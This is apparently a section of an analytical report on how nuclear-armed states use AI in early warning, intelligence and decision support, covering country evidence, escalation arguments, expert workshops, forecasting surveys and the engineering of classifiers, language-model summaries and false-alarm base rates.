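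Scharre and Depp's account of the Pentagon's priorities and The New Republic's account of the danger could both be right. Scharre and Depp discuss AI in America's own nuclear operations, while The New Republic warns about conventional tools aimed at other countries' nuclear weapons. If the Pentagon is putting most of its effort into intelligence and planning, as Scharre and Depp say, it is investing in the capabilities that left-of-launch operations need. A Russian or Chinese planner would care about those capabilities whether or not an American budget labelled them nuclear.

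### China: contracts and conditional verbs

China's official publications describe principles more than equipment. A November 2025 white paper lists early warning, command and control, missile penetration and rapid response among the capabilities of China's nuclear force, and the passage that Saalman quotes does not mention AI. Most of what outsiders know about the command system comes from secondary sources. A 2024 study for the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research body, concluded that nuclear orders would probably go straight from the Central Military Commission, China's highest military authority, to the launch units. Neither source shows where China might use AI.

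Purchasing records provide the firmest evidence. In August 2020 China's Strategic Support Force ordered a system from Beijing Uxsino Software to analyse geographical data. The same year, its units and the institutes of a state-owned space company ordered image analysis and data fusion systems for satellites. Such satellites could help find American ships or missile sites, for conventional or nuclear purposes. The records show who ordered what, but they are six years old and do not prove that the systems were delivered.

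Claims about finished systems need more caution. Saalman reports that China fitted AI to its Jilin-1 satellite in April 2022 and that it identified small objects with 95 per cent precision. She adds that an AI-powered satellite tracked the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman in May 2022. The article she cites for this appeared in April 2022, so it cannot support the May date, though the tracking may well have happened.

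On missile warning, Saalman cites a 2022 newspaper report that researchers at the Air Force Early Warning Academy had worked on AI to predict the path of hypersonic weapons. In 2015, a state-owned missile company began researching how to recognise targets with deep learning, a form of machine learning, and how to combine data from several radars. Neither project amounts to a working part of a warning system. Saalman's statement that AI "would" improve the precision of nuclear-capable missiles such as the DF-26 is an argument about what would be useful. Chinese discussions of AI do not cover the country's submarine missiles. Language models are further along in less sensitive work. The Chinese military is reported to use DeepSeek for non-combat support and to have tried out commercial models in simulations of enemy behaviour.

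Chinese journal articles are plentiful, but they can mislead readers about what China has. In a 2018 article, researchers at Tsinghua University argued that AI could give leaders more reliable information in a crisis, but also that American AI could find mobile missile launchers and weaken China's ability to retaliate. The article helps explain why China might want AI, but it does not show which systems China has. Saalman points out that much of this writing draws on Western publications and American programmes. An American analyst reading a Chinese paper on AI and missiles could easily mistake a summary of American research for evidence of a Chinese project.

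### India: official silence

India described its nuclear command structure in 2003. A Political Council, chaired by the prime minister, is the only body that can authorise nuclear use, and a second council under the national security adviser carries out its orders. India has published very little about AI in that structure. The defence ministry's long 2022 catalogue of military AI projects does not contain the word "nuclear", and Indian diplomats refused to discuss the subject with Saalman.

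The most direct evidence concerns the use of AI in missile production. In February 2025, according to an Indian defence news site, the director of a government missile laboratory said the laboratory was using AI to streamline production of several missiles, including the nuclear-capable Agni and Prithvi. Using AI in production does not mean that the missiles themselves contain it.

The evidence on aircraft is weaker than it looks. Saalman writes that India's Rafale fighters, which can carry nuclear weapons, include an AI accelerator from the French company Thales that speeds up image processing. She says India received the aircraft between 2016 and 2022, but one of the articles she cites is a November 2024 report on an upgrade to the Rafale's targeting pod. It is not clear that India's aircraft have the upgrade. She also lists semiconductor factories and facial recognition as technologies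 that could have nuclear uses, but these are too common in modern economies to be evidence that a country is using AI in its nuclear forces.

### Russia, Britain, France and Pakistan

There is less documentation for the other four states. SIPRI published an early country-by-country study in 2020, and the European Leadership Network, a London-based group of former officials and experts, commissioned papers in 2023 on how nuclear-armed states think about AI. Papers like the network's are a better source on states' attitudes than on their equipment.

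Russia's clearest official statement came in March 2018, when President Vladimir Putin announced a nuclear-powered underwater drone, later known as Poseidon, meant to carry a nuclear warhead between continents. Analysts infer that it needs a good deal of autonomy, since radio signals do not travel far through seawater. But a drone can follow a planned route using ordinary navigation software, so Putin's announcement is not evidence of machine learning. Perimeter is not evidence of it either, since Soviet engineers automated that system decades before modern AI.

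Britain's Ministry of Defence said in 2022 that it would keep human political control of its nuclear weapons regardless of how it used AI in its strategic systems. This statement allows for AI in those systems but does not show whether they use any. France joined Britain and the United States in a similar commitment that year. The Thales image processor is the most specific French example in Saalman's study, and it matters for France too because French Rafales carry the country's air-launched nuclear missile. But faster image processing on an aircraft does not show that AI has any part in a French launch decision.

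Pakistan's air force opened a centre for AI and computing in 2020 for general military purposes. Any claim that Pakistan uses AI in its nuclear forces would rest almost entirely on inference from such conventional work or from its rivalry with India.

### States and functions compared

In the table, "strong" means officials or well-placed experts describe AI in use. "Moderate" means a stated official plan, a contract or a credible account of work under way, and "weak" means research, an unconfirmed report or an inference. A dash means the sources discussed above document nothing specific. The ratings cover all kinds of AI, including older rule-based systems, and many of the examples also serve conventional forces.

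| State | Warning | Intelligence | Planning | Communications | Delivery systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Strong for rule-based data merging | Strong, mostly for conventional war | Moderate: STRATCOM's stated plans | Moderate: work on NC3 cybersecurity | Moderate for bomber maintenance; none shown in missiles |
| China | Weak: research on tracking | Moderate: satellite contracts | Weak: simulations | – | Weak: inferred from need |
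| India | – | Weak: Rafale equipment | – | – | Moderate for missile production only |
| Russia | – | – | – | – | Weak: Poseidon's autonomy |
| Britain | – | – | – | – | – |
| France | – | Weak: Rafale imaging | – | – | – |
| Pakistan | – | – | – | – | – |

The table reflects governments' openness at least as much as their use of AI. The American row is full partly because the Pentagon publishes answers to questions from Congress. Russia's row is nearly empty, but that doesn't show that Russia uses less AI than India.

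### Plans, products and labels

Even a complete set of public documents would not reliably show whether a planned system is in service. Cotton said that STRATCOM "will use" AI, and the Air Force announced plans for pods on its B-52s, but military programmes are often delayed, cut back or cancelled. Better evidence would be an acceptance test, a training manual or an official's description of using the system, but for nuclear systems such evidence is usually secret. A secret programme may also be working well without having left any public trace.

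Official documents also often leave unclear what "AI" refers to. A budget line for "AI" might pay for a trained model, computing power, cleaning up old databases, or rule-based software that the previous budget called automation. Officials have an incentive to use the fashionable term when their superiors demand an AI-first force. The distinction matters because rule-based programs and trained models fail differently. To tell them apart, an analyst would need to know what data, if any, the software learned from and how its engineers tested it, but contract notices seldom include either.

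## Arguments and expert workshops on how AI could cause escalation

Contracts and testimony show what a military is buying, but little about how the purchase would affect a crisis. To study that, researchers mostly have to reason through how a crisis could escalate, step by step, and then test their reasoning with other experts in workshops.

Two early studies shaped this debate. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) drew on three workshops at RAND, a US research organisation with long ties to the military. *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues, 2020), a SIPRI study, addressed the same question with workshops in Sweden, China, Sri Lanka and New York. SIPRI's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Chernavskikh and Palayer, June 2025) looks mainly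 at AI in conventional warfare.

Writers on escalation usually distinguish three kinds. Deliberate escalation is intended. Inadvertent escalation occurs when a state crosses a rival's threshold without expecting to, and accidental escalation results from a mistake or an unauthorised act. Most arguments about AI concern inadvertent escalation, though it may end in a deliberate launch by a frightened leader.

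### Less time to decide

Chernavskikh and Palayer argue that AI will speed up warfare and leave decision-makers less time, making them more likely to misread events and overreact. This could lead to nuclear war only if AI sped up at least one side's operations and the faster pace made waiting riskier for leaders. The time pressure would also have to worsen their judgement, and their nuclear forces would have to be able to launch before anyone corrected the mistake.

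The claim that faster operations would leave leaders less time for a nuclear decision is doubtful, because AI does not make missiles fly faster. AI would put time pressure on leaders mainly during the conventional fighting beforehand, when a day might bring as many strikes and losses as a week once did.

The danger also depends on how a country keeps its weapons. Russia and the United States can launch some of their missiles within minutes. France has no policy of launching on warning. China and India typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, which would give them more time to discover a hasty misjudgement.

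### Advice that a leader cannot check

Decision-support software may describe a situation, predict what will happen next or recommend an action. Chernavskikh and Palayer think that even software that only describes a situation can push a commander towards escalation, because the layout of a display and the wording of a summary affect the conclusions people draw. The argument is that a commander who cannot see how the software reached its output, and has no time to check it, may accept output that leaves out something important. The commander still makes the decision, but without that information.

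This explains why a leader might get bad advice, but not why the advice would favour attack. Software that no one can check could just as easily reassure a leader wrongly. Chernavskikh and Palayer suggest that training data may be biased towards escalation and that software lacks the empathy and moral inhibitions that restrain people. They also cite tests of language models in fictional crises, which are a different kind of evidence.

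Geist and Lohn describe the opposite error, in which software misses a real attack. An enemy might find a pattern of launches that the defender's software would classify as harmless even with the missiles in the air. The enemy might then attack because it expected no retaliation. Opaque advice can therefore wrongly encourage either action or inaction, and the claim that it makes leaders more likely to act needs separate evidence.

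Chernavskikh and Palayer have stronger reasons to doubt predictions about people. Software can calculate where a ballistic missile will land because the missile obeys physical laws. It is much less reliable at inferring intentions from an enemy's actions, and leaders care most about intentions in a nuclear crisis. Human advisers are not very good at this either, as the Soviet war scare of 1983 suggests.

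The risk from AI advice also depends on how many people decide whether to launch. One person can order a nuclear strike in the United States, Russia or France, whereas China may require a collective decision. In a collective decision, a second or third person has a chance to object to a bad recommendation, unless they have all relied on the same AI output.

### Conventional weapons that threaten nuclear forces

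Many military systems serve both conventional and nuclear purposes, an overlap analysts call entanglement. American early-warning satellites detect both conventional and nuclear missiles, and Russia's Iskander launcher can fire either kind. In *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk*, another SIPRI paper, Wan (2026) warns that the growing mix of nuclear and non-nuclear capabilities on land, at sea, in outer space and in cyberspace creates new paths to nuclear use that governments have not thoroughly explored.

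AI matters to this argument because it can make drones, sensors and missiles autonomous, meaning that they carry out part of their task without a human operator. If autonomous sensors and weapons become good enough to find mobile launchers, submarines or command posts, a state whose opponent has them could lose part of its nuclear force before anyone has used a nuclear weapon. The opponent may want them only for a conventional war, but the state cannot be sure of that, and in a crisis it may decide to fire first.

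Geist and Lohn argue that threatening missile launchers with conventional weapons could be worse for stability than threatening them with nuclear ones. A nuclear threat is hard to believe because carrying it out would start a nuclear war, so the more believable conventional threat puts more pressure on the other side.

The idea is older than modern AI. In the late 1980s, an American research project called the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment tried to use rule-based AI to turn reconnaissance data into plans for attacking Soviet mobile missiles. Crewed B-2 bombers would then carry out the attacks. Whether today's technology can find such forces is an engineering problem. Chernavskikh and Palayer accept that the main retaliatory forces of advanced nuclear states will probably survive in the near term, even against AI. They see more danger for states with small, less varied arsenals,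 such as India, Pakistan and North Korea.

### Fear of losing the ability to retaliate

Geist and Lohn's best-known argument is that a state that believes its enemy can find its missiles may act on that belief even if the technology does not work. They add that a system that almost works might be more dangerous than one that does, because it creates uncertainty.

Suppose, for example, that a country has 100 mobile launchers and its rival's new software is supposed to find 95 of them. A cautious leader in the rival country would not attack, because five launchers would survive. But a cautious leader in the first country would worry that the software might find all 100, and might prepare to fire early to prevent an attack that the rival would never have ordered.

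Instead of firing early, a country can respond to this fear by building more missiles, hiding them better or planning to launch them under attack. Geist and Lohn point out that some of these measures reduce one danger but increase another. Near-automatic retaliation discourages a surprise attack, but in a crisis, when both sides are moving forces to send signals, it could turn a misunderstanding into a war.

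Geist and Lohn's main example is Russia, which planned around 2000 to scrap its large missiles in silos and rely on mobile ones. Its leaders later seem to have lost confidence that the mobile missiles would survive an attack, and they invested in Sarmat, a new large missile for silos. Because an enemy can target a silo, Geist and Lohn see the decision as close to a policy of launching under attack. Chernavskikh and Palayer similarly think that worry about American conventional weapons is probably one cause of China's nuclear build-up. Both examples fit the argument, but they depend on guesses about motives. Russia also worries about American missile defences, and AI was at most a small part of what either country feared when it made these plans.

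### A crisis over one radar

An imagined crisis shows how the arguments connect. Countries A and B both have nuclear weapons and are fighting a limited conventional war. A's officers use an AI system to choose targets whose destruction would help their aircraft get through B's defences. The system puts a large radar near the top of its list. B uses this radar to track aircraft and also to detect nuclear missiles.

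The system may have ranked the radar only by its value in the air war. If the screen shows a high score without the reasons, the officers can't check the ranking and may not notice that it ignores the radar's nuclear role. An analyst who knew what the radar was for could stop the strike at this point, as could a list of forbidden targets that included it.

The recommendation then reaches a commander who has dozens of others to approve that hour. Time pressure matters here, but A creates most of it. A large warning radar is fixed in place, so the commander could wait a day and ask. A rule that political leaders must approve any attack on nuclear warning systems would force that delay.

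After the strike, B's leaders have to guess why A did it. A may have wanted to clear a path for its aircraft or to blind B before a nuclear attack. If B has satellites that can detect missile launches and they detect none, its leaders have good reason to wait. They have less evidence to judge by if the radar was their only source, or if A has also interfered with the satellites. A prompt and believable message from A would help.

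B's interpretation also depends on what it believed before the war. If its leaders already think A's software can find their mobile missiles, the loss of the radar looks like the start of an attempt to disarm B. They send the missiles out of their garrisons and raise their alert level. These steps would be less urgent if B had submarines that its leaders trusted to survive.

A's surveillance software then detects the missiles leaving and predicts that B is preparing to launch. The software has inferred B's intention from the movement, but B would also move the missiles if it only wanted to protect them. Officers might avoid this mistake if they asked for the defensive explanation as well as the aggressive one.

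Finally, one side has to launch. This is the largest step and the one that the arguments about AI explain least. A leader would have to believe that nuclear war was almost certain and that firing first would leave the country better off than waiting. Secure retaliatory forces on both sides make the second belief hard to hold.

Something close to the beginning of this scenario has happened. Chernavskikh and Palayer report that Ukraine has used drones with AI against Russian bomber bases and early-warning radar. In November 2024 Russia revised its nuclear doctrine to put more emphasis on attacks from the air, including by drones, but it has not used a nuclear weapon. This is mildly reassuring, but Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia had less reason to think a nuclear strike would follow than if American drones had hit the radar.

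The story has six steps: the recommendation, the approval, B's suspicion, the alert, A's misreading of the alert and the launch. If each step had a 50 per cent chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence would have a probability of 0.5^6, or about 1.6 per cent. At 80 per cent per step, it would be about 26 per cent. No one has data that would favour either estimate. A detailed and plausible story therefore shows that a path to war exists, but not how often a crisis would follow it. This story also doesn't compare the AI with human planners, who might have picked the same radar without it.

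### The case that AI would reduce the risk

Some of the same technology could make leaders slower to act. If software cut the assessment of a warning from four minutes to one, the leader could have three more minutes to think. Software that compared NORAD's display with the sensor data could also have shown within seconds that the November 1979 alarm was false, perhaps before any aircraft took off, provided that it reported the mismatch. Whether AI shortens or lengthens deliberation depends partly on whether military planners use the minutes it saves to act sooner or leave them to the president.

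Geist and Lohn think more reliable warning could ease the conflict between making retaliation certain and avoiding a launch on a false alarm. Fewer false alarms would reduce the danger even if states still planned to launch under attack.

Better information might also prevent the radar strike. In his essay for the Federation of American Scientists meeting, Austin Long suggests that using machine learning to select targets may reduce the risk of errors like the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. The same kind of software makes the mistake in the imagined crisis, but with access to the right records it could show a planner that the radar is also used to warn of nuclear attack.

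AI could also reassure a state that it would be able to retaliate. Participants in the RAND workshops argued that every destabilising technology has a stabilising counter. Machine learning is easy to fool, so a country that knows how to deceive its enemy's image-analysis software may feel safer about its hidden missiles. Good intelligence also makes it harder to prepare an attack in secret. Geist and Lohn suggest that if allies could see that no attack was coming, the United States might need fewer weapons to reassure them, and a smaller American arsenal would worry its rivals less. They also consider sharing software that advises on escalation with an enemy, so that the enemy could see which actions would provoke a response, although it could also use that knowledge to act just short of provoking one.

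They list demanding conditions for this outcome: all the states would need similar intelligence, peaceful intentions and justified confidence in their systems. If only one side had better intelligence, the other would feel more exposed. A state that thought it could predict its rival's reactions might also take more risks. The workshop participants agreed that the most dangerous time would come just after AI made something new possible, when errors and misunderstandings were most likely. AI could later become safer than the people it assisted, but several countries would first have to get through that early period.

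A different objection is that politics affects nuclear risk far more than software does. The best evidence is *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network. The median participant thought that violent conflict between Russia and NATO would triple the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. Learning that missile submarines had become easier to detect would not have changed the median participant's forecast. This counts against the view that threats to hidden forces are among AI's worst effects.

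However, the arguments about AI mostly assume that a crisis has already begun; the radar story, for example, starts in the middle of a war. Even if politics largely determines how many crises occur, technology still affects how many end in nuclear use. The objection is a good reason not to treat AI as the main cause of nuclear danger, but it does not show that AI has no effect.

### How workshops produce their findings

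The organiser of an expert workshop chooses a question, invites people, and usually gives them something to read or a crisis to imagine. The participants discuss it in groups, and the organiser writes up what they said, generally without naming them. The RAND workshops show how each of these choices affects the result.

RAND held its first meeting in Santa Monica on 1 May 2017, with 16 participants, many of them its own researchers. They worked from scenarios that included a resurgent Russia and Pakistan forcing India to withdraw by using small nuclear weapons. At the second meeting, in San Francisco, seven of the 19 participants said they worked on AI, five on national security and three on both. A group of mostly nuclear specialists concluded that AI could let a state track and target its enemy's retaliatory forces. Another group, which included a prominent expert on training neural networks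 to produce convincing fakes, disagreed because it thought the enemy could always fool the software. The 15 people at the third meeting, near Washington, reached no consensus on this point. Geist and Lohn suspect most of them did not know the technical details.

Geist and Lohn sorted the opinions they heard into three camps. "Complacents" thought the tasks that would upset the nuclear balance were too hard for AI. "Alarmists" thought AI would make existing forces vulnerable or should have no part in nuclear decisions. "Subversionists" focused on an enemy's ability to trick AI. Participants broadly agreed that AI could seriously undermine nuclear stability by 2040, but disagreed on how. Geist and Lohn also warn that their AI experts were probably more interested in AI safety than most of their colleagues, so the complacent view may have been under-represented. This makes the consensus much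 weaker evidence, since people who expect a technology to have little effect on nuclear war seldom attend meetings about it.

SIPRI's workshop in Stockholm on 22–23 September 2025 brought together diplomats and specialists in nuclear weapons, military AI and arms control. They came from a wider range of countries, including seven of the nine nuclear-armed states. According to SIPRI's announcement, participants discussed three scenarios to develop specific measures to reduce risk. The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation that also paid for Chernavskikh and Palayer's paper, funded the event. In the announcement, SIPRI did not name the two absent nuclear-armed states or report where participants agreed and disagreed, but it promised a later publication. The meeting is evidence that experts from rival states will discuss the subject together, but the announcement gives no new support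 for any particular path to war.

The question was also narrow. SIPRI asked participants whether military AI creates new escalation risks or makes existing ones worse. A participant who thought AI would reduce the risk would have had to challenge the question. Elsewhere, SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) credits AI with better strategic warning and targeting, while warning of new vulnerabilities.

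The Federation of American Scientists and the Future of Life Institute held a meeting with a more balanced agenda in Washington on 10 February 2026. More than 60 participants discussed what AI policy could learn from the nuclear age and how AI might reduce nuclear risks. Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat, and Representative Don Bacon, a Republican, also gave their views. Participants agreed that the danger depends on how AI is used, and rejected a simple division into people for and against AI. Their most consistent worry was speed. One panellist argued that delay can itself calm a crisis, because talking through diplomats and other human channels gives governments time to hold back.

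The speakers did not agree on whether AI would increase or reduce nuclear risk overall. Some named clear limits, such as never weakening existing fail-safes. They were sceptical that governments could build an equivalent of the nuclear non-proliferation system for AI. Several said that policymakers often do not understand what current models can do, and that developers know little about nuclear operations. If they are right, a workshop needs both groups to judge an escalation scenario, and even then the two may misunderstand each other.

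The federation's report describes opinion with words like "some" and "several", so readers cannot tell how many participants held a view. The policy proposals are the federation's own, and it notes that participants did not necessarily endorse them. The participants' agreement that risk varies between uses of AI was not wholly independent, because before the meeting they had been given Long's essay, which ranks those uses from safer to riskier. Workshops like this are good at finding steps toward escalation that one specialist would have missed, as in the dispute at RAND over fooling software, but they are poor at measuring how likely those steps are. Having more participants does not solve this problem. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) describes an assembly on AI and nuclear war in July 2026 with more than 200 participants, including Nobel laureates.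 They adopted a declaration that shows their concern but does not measure the probability of war.

### Forecasts of nuclear war

In a forecasting survey, Williams and colleagues asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters" (people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions) for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median estimate was 5 per cent among the experts and 1 per cent among the superforecasters. Spread evenly over 21 years, these come to about 0.24 and 0.05 per cent a year. Participants typically spent about nine hours on the two parts of the survey.

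The experts also disagreed widely, with the middle half giving answers between 1 and 18.5 per cent. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), which ran a pilot study comparing skilled forecasters with nuclear experts, treats such disagreement as a rough guide to how uncertain the forecasts are. Past outcomes are of little use in judging which forecasts are more accurate. In 2005, a survey of 79 experts for Senator Richard Lugar produced a median forecast of 20 per cent for a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack occurred, but even if the forecast was exactly right, there was an 80 per cent chance of that outcome.

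These forecasts do not isolate the effect of AI. Some participants in Williams and colleagues' survey mentioned new military technologies, among many other things, as a reason for a higher estimate. The survey's summary and its tables on detonations, conflicts and the spread of nuclear weapons include no event that involves AI. The closest results concern mechanisms that AI might affect. Greater entanglement of nuclear and conventional forces raised forecasts slightly, and more detectable submarines left the median unchanged. The median expert thought that a secure crisis network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states would cut the risk by a quarter. After the radar strike, A could use such a network to send B its explanation.

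The Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*, an abstract of a later article on the survey, reports that respondents considered it relatively less important to end the American president's sole authority to launch. This result also fits poorly with the argument that sole authority makes bad advice more dangerous, but respondents were judging nuclear risk in general, not the risk from a president who relies on AI.

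For *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape*, Wehsener, Walker and colleagues (2022) worked with the forecasting platform Metaculus, whose professional forecasters estimated the probability that neural networks would become an essential part of nuclear command systems by 2028. The median was 20 per cent for the United States and 15 per cent for China. To count, adoption also had to be credibly reported in public by 2038, so these figures combine the chance of adoption with the chance that the public would learn of it. One forecaster put these chances at 60 and 35 per cent for the United States, which gives 21 per cent, and at 70 and 15 per cent for China, which gives about 10. This forecaster's estimate was therefore lower for China only because the public seemed less likely to learn of adoption there. The forecasts do not cover whether adoption would make war more likely.

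A survey could ask how much the risk of war would rise if a country put AI into its warning system. But Williams and colleagues caution that a forecast can change because an event is a sign of something else. News of an arms control treaty might lower a forecast because it suggests that relations have improved, even if the treaty itself does nothing. News that a country had rushed AI into its warning system might raise a forecast because it suggests that the country is frightened. To isolate the AI's effect, forecasters would have to compare two worlds with the same politics, one with the AI and one without. The difference would also be small. If AI raised the risk by a fifth, the median expert's forecast would rise from 5 to 6 per cent, a change much smaller than the gap between experts and superforecasters.

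## Engineering analysis of AI in early warning and decision support

Engineers can start by studying what mistakes a particular kind of software would make with a particular kind of data, and whether anyone would notice. This problem is narrower than estimating the overall risk of nuclear war, and they can solve part of it without access to secret information, because satellite sensors obey ordinary physics and military classifiers learn in much the same way as civilian ones.

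### How a classifier would read a launch

An early-warning satellite measures infrared light, and its software must first distinguish real heat sources from sensor noise. Engineers set the detection threshold by choosing how often they can accept mistaking noise for a heat source. *A Computational Framework for Cross-Domain Mission Design and Onboard Cognitive Decision Support* (2026), a preprint on satellite design, models a sensor with a threshold that noise crosses once in a million readings. Seen from about 36,000 kilometres up, a long-range missile's plume would give a signal roughly 780,000 times as strong as the noise, so the sensor would almost never miss it. The airframe of an SR-71, a very fast spy plane, would give a signal only about eight times as strong as the noise, but the sensor would still detect it 99.9 per cent of the time.

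Noise is therefore unlikely to hide a missile, but it can still produce false readings. At this threshold, a sensor with a million pixels would average about one per image. Software can filter these out by linking bright points in successive images into a track and dropping the ones that do not persist. The remaining points come from real heat or light, and the difficulty is telling an attack from a missile test, a satellite launch or, as in 1983, sunlight on clouds.

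A trained classifier could take over at this point. It would receive the track's brightness, speed and height over time, compare them with patterns from its training, and give each possible label a score, such as 0.97 for "ballistic missile" and 0.03 for "space launch". A radar classifier would do the same with the strength of an echo and the object's path. Agahi (2026) reports in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, an article for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing such software for the US Space Force in 2024, using an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is a missile.

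The system then issues an alert if the score crosses a preset threshold. Saltini and colleagues describe such thresholds in existing warning systems, where a strong heat signature or a ballistic path automatically triggers an alert. Vladislav Chernavskikh notes in a background paper for SIPRI (2024) that those systems use rule-based AI.

In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies for AI software to identify space and missile threats. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) reports that the software would combine video, satellite images, radar and classified intelligence reports and issue "confidence-scored alerts" within five seconds. The alerts could go to an analyst or straight into an automated process. ExecutiveGov's *DOW Seeks AI Tools to Track Space & Missile Threats*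 (2026) adds that the Pentagon wants high-confidence alerts even when the data are degraded. The request is not specific to nuclear attack, but it shows what the Pentagon wants from such tools.

### Where a classifier would go wrong

A classifier needs examples, and no one has recorded a nuclear missile attack on a nuclear-armed state. Developers have plenty of data on test launches and space launches, so a classifier could probably learn to recognise a rocket, but it would have to learn from simulations what an attack looks like.

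*IRASNet* (2024) reports that classifiers trained only on synthetic radar images tend to lose accuracy on real ones, and that security restrictions often keep researchers from getting real military images to correct the problem. In *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022), researchers trained classifiers on simulated images of vehicles and tested them on real measurements. By deliberately varying the simulated images, they raised accuracy to as much as 75 per cent. That figure doesn't carry over to missile warning, because a rocket plume against a cold background is easier to recognise than a vehicle on the ground. But training on simulations poses the same underlying problem for missile warning, since a simulation contains only what its designers knew or guessed about an enemy's attack.

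Real conditions can also drift from the training data. A new type of missile may fly differently, and sensors change as they age. A simple classifier has no "none of these" option, so it divides its score among its existing labels and may give a high score to a bad match. Developers can add an "unknown" label or a separate test for unfamiliar inputs, but they then have to decide what officers should do when the software reports an unknown object during a crisis.

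An enemy can also create such conditions on purpose, by tampering with the training examples or with what the sensors receive. Hiding a missile's plume from an infrared satellite would be very hard because the plume is so bright. Adding false signals, or making a real launch resemble a harmless one, looks more feasible. SIPRI cites cybersecurity research in which hardening a system against deception often made it worse at detecting new threats. That loss would be hard to accept in a warning system, since a real attack would itself be new.

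All of this makes the confidence score unreliable. Engineers call a score calibrated if about 90 per cent of the objects that score 90 per cent turn out to be what the software said. They can check this against test launches but not against attacks. Degraded data make the problem worse, and the Pentagon has requested high confidence in those conditions, where calibration is hardest to verify.

### Language models, summaries and options

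An LLM would probably be used after the sensors have collected their data. It breaks text into small pieces and repeatedly predicts a likely next piece. An officer would give it intelligence reports and sensor logs and instruct it to summarize them. Many systems first search a database and add the relevant documents to the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, a technical primer for the Institute for Security and Technology, note that this reduces invented content. The model can still add a detail that none of the documents contains, because it writes the summary by prediction.

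Omissions from an AI-generated summary are harder to spot than fabricated claims, because an officer can check a suspicious claim against the original reports but would have to read all of them to find what was left out. A summary can also drop a qualification, so that "possible launch preparations" becomes "launch preparations". People make this mistake too, as the literature on China's AI shows, but a model's error could reach every command post that receives the same summary.

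Drafting options is a harder task. The model would take an assessment of the situation, a list of available forces and the leader's aims, and write several courses of action with arguments for each. Ordinary software could check parts of the result, such as whether the weapons in an option exist and can reach their targets, but not the prediction that an enemy would back down after a limited strike. Chernavskikh points out that models have few real nuclear crises to learn from, especially ones involving several nuclear powers. The model would have to rely on history books, theory and fiction about nuclear war.

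Asking a model to explain its recommendation helps only a little. Mishra and Reiner say step-by-step reasoning makes a model's thinking more transparent and verifiable, but the explanation is also text the model predicts. A reader can check the logic and facts in the explanation, but not whether those steps produced the recommendation.

Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who once ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, considers LLMs an underestimated risk, and a more immediate one than their distance from nuclear command suggests. His *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) calls even the advanced reasoning models of the time too brittle, skewed and opaque for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. Models have improved quickly since September 2025, so "brittle" may be out of date, but better models would still have no more nuclear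 crises to learn from.

### What one alarm is worth

Even a very accurate warning system can produce mostly false alarms if the base rate of attacks, meaning how often they occur, is extremely low. A small error rate across a huge number of harmless moments then produces more false alarms than true ones.

Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

P(attack | alarm) = P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) ÷ [P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) + P(alarm | no attack) × P(no attack)]

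In an illustrative example not based on any real system, the prior, meaning the chance that an attack is under way before any alarm is considered, is 1 in 100,000. The sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1 in 1,000 harmless occasions. In ten million occasions, there would be 100 attacks, of which the sensor would detect 99, and about 10,000 false alarms. Only about 1 per cent of alarms would be true. If the software made one judgement a day, there would on average be an attack every 274 years and a false alarm about every three years.

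| Illustrative case | Prior chance of attack | Chance of alarm if attacked | Chance of alarm if not | Chance that the alarm is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime, one sensor | 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 1 in 1,000 | about 1% |
| Peacetime, a tenth of the false alarms | 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 1 in 10,000 | about 9% |
| Crisis, original sensor | 1 in 100 | 99% | 1 in 1,000 | about 91% |
| Peacetime, two independent sensors | 1 in 100,000 | 98% | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 91% |
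| Peacetime, two sensors that share errors | 1 in 100,000 | 98% | 1 in 10,000 | about 9% |

Even a tenfold cut in false alarms, which would be a major engineering success, would leave more than nine in ten alarms false. In the crisis case, the sensor is no better than in the first case, but its alarm is probably true because an attack was already much more likely.

The crisis figure of 91 per cent holds only if the sensor makes no more mistakes in a crisis than in peacetime, but jamming, missile tests and unusual troop movements could all confuse it. If the false-alarm rate also rose tenfold, to 1 in 100, the chance that an alarm was true would fall to 50 per cent. The figure also depends on how likely an attack seemed before the alarm, which is a judgement made by frightened people. Even with the original false-alarm rate, a leader who put the danger at 1 in 100 when it was really 1 in 10,000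 would think an alarm 91 per cent likely to be true when the real chance was 9 per cent. Software can't correct this error without a better estimate of the enemy's intentions, and intentions are what it predicts worst.

A confidence score can hide the base rate. Suppose that developers trained a classifier on equal numbers of simulated attacks and harmless events. The prior would then be 1 in 2, and an alarm from the original sensor would be right 99.9 per cent of the time. But if an officer saw "99.9 per cent" on a screen in peacetime, the alarm would have only a 1 per cent chance of being true. Developers can adjust the score for the real base rate, but someone would have to choose that rate and update it as the political situation changed.

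### Two sensors, one mistake

Adding a second sensor helps far more than a tenfold improvement in the first, provided that the two err independently. Each has a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, so both would give false alarms for the same harmless event only once in a million such events. The chance that an attack is real rises from 1 per cent after one alarm to about 91 per cent after both. However, a rule requiring both alarms would miss about 2 per cent of attacks, compared with 1 per cent for a single sensor.

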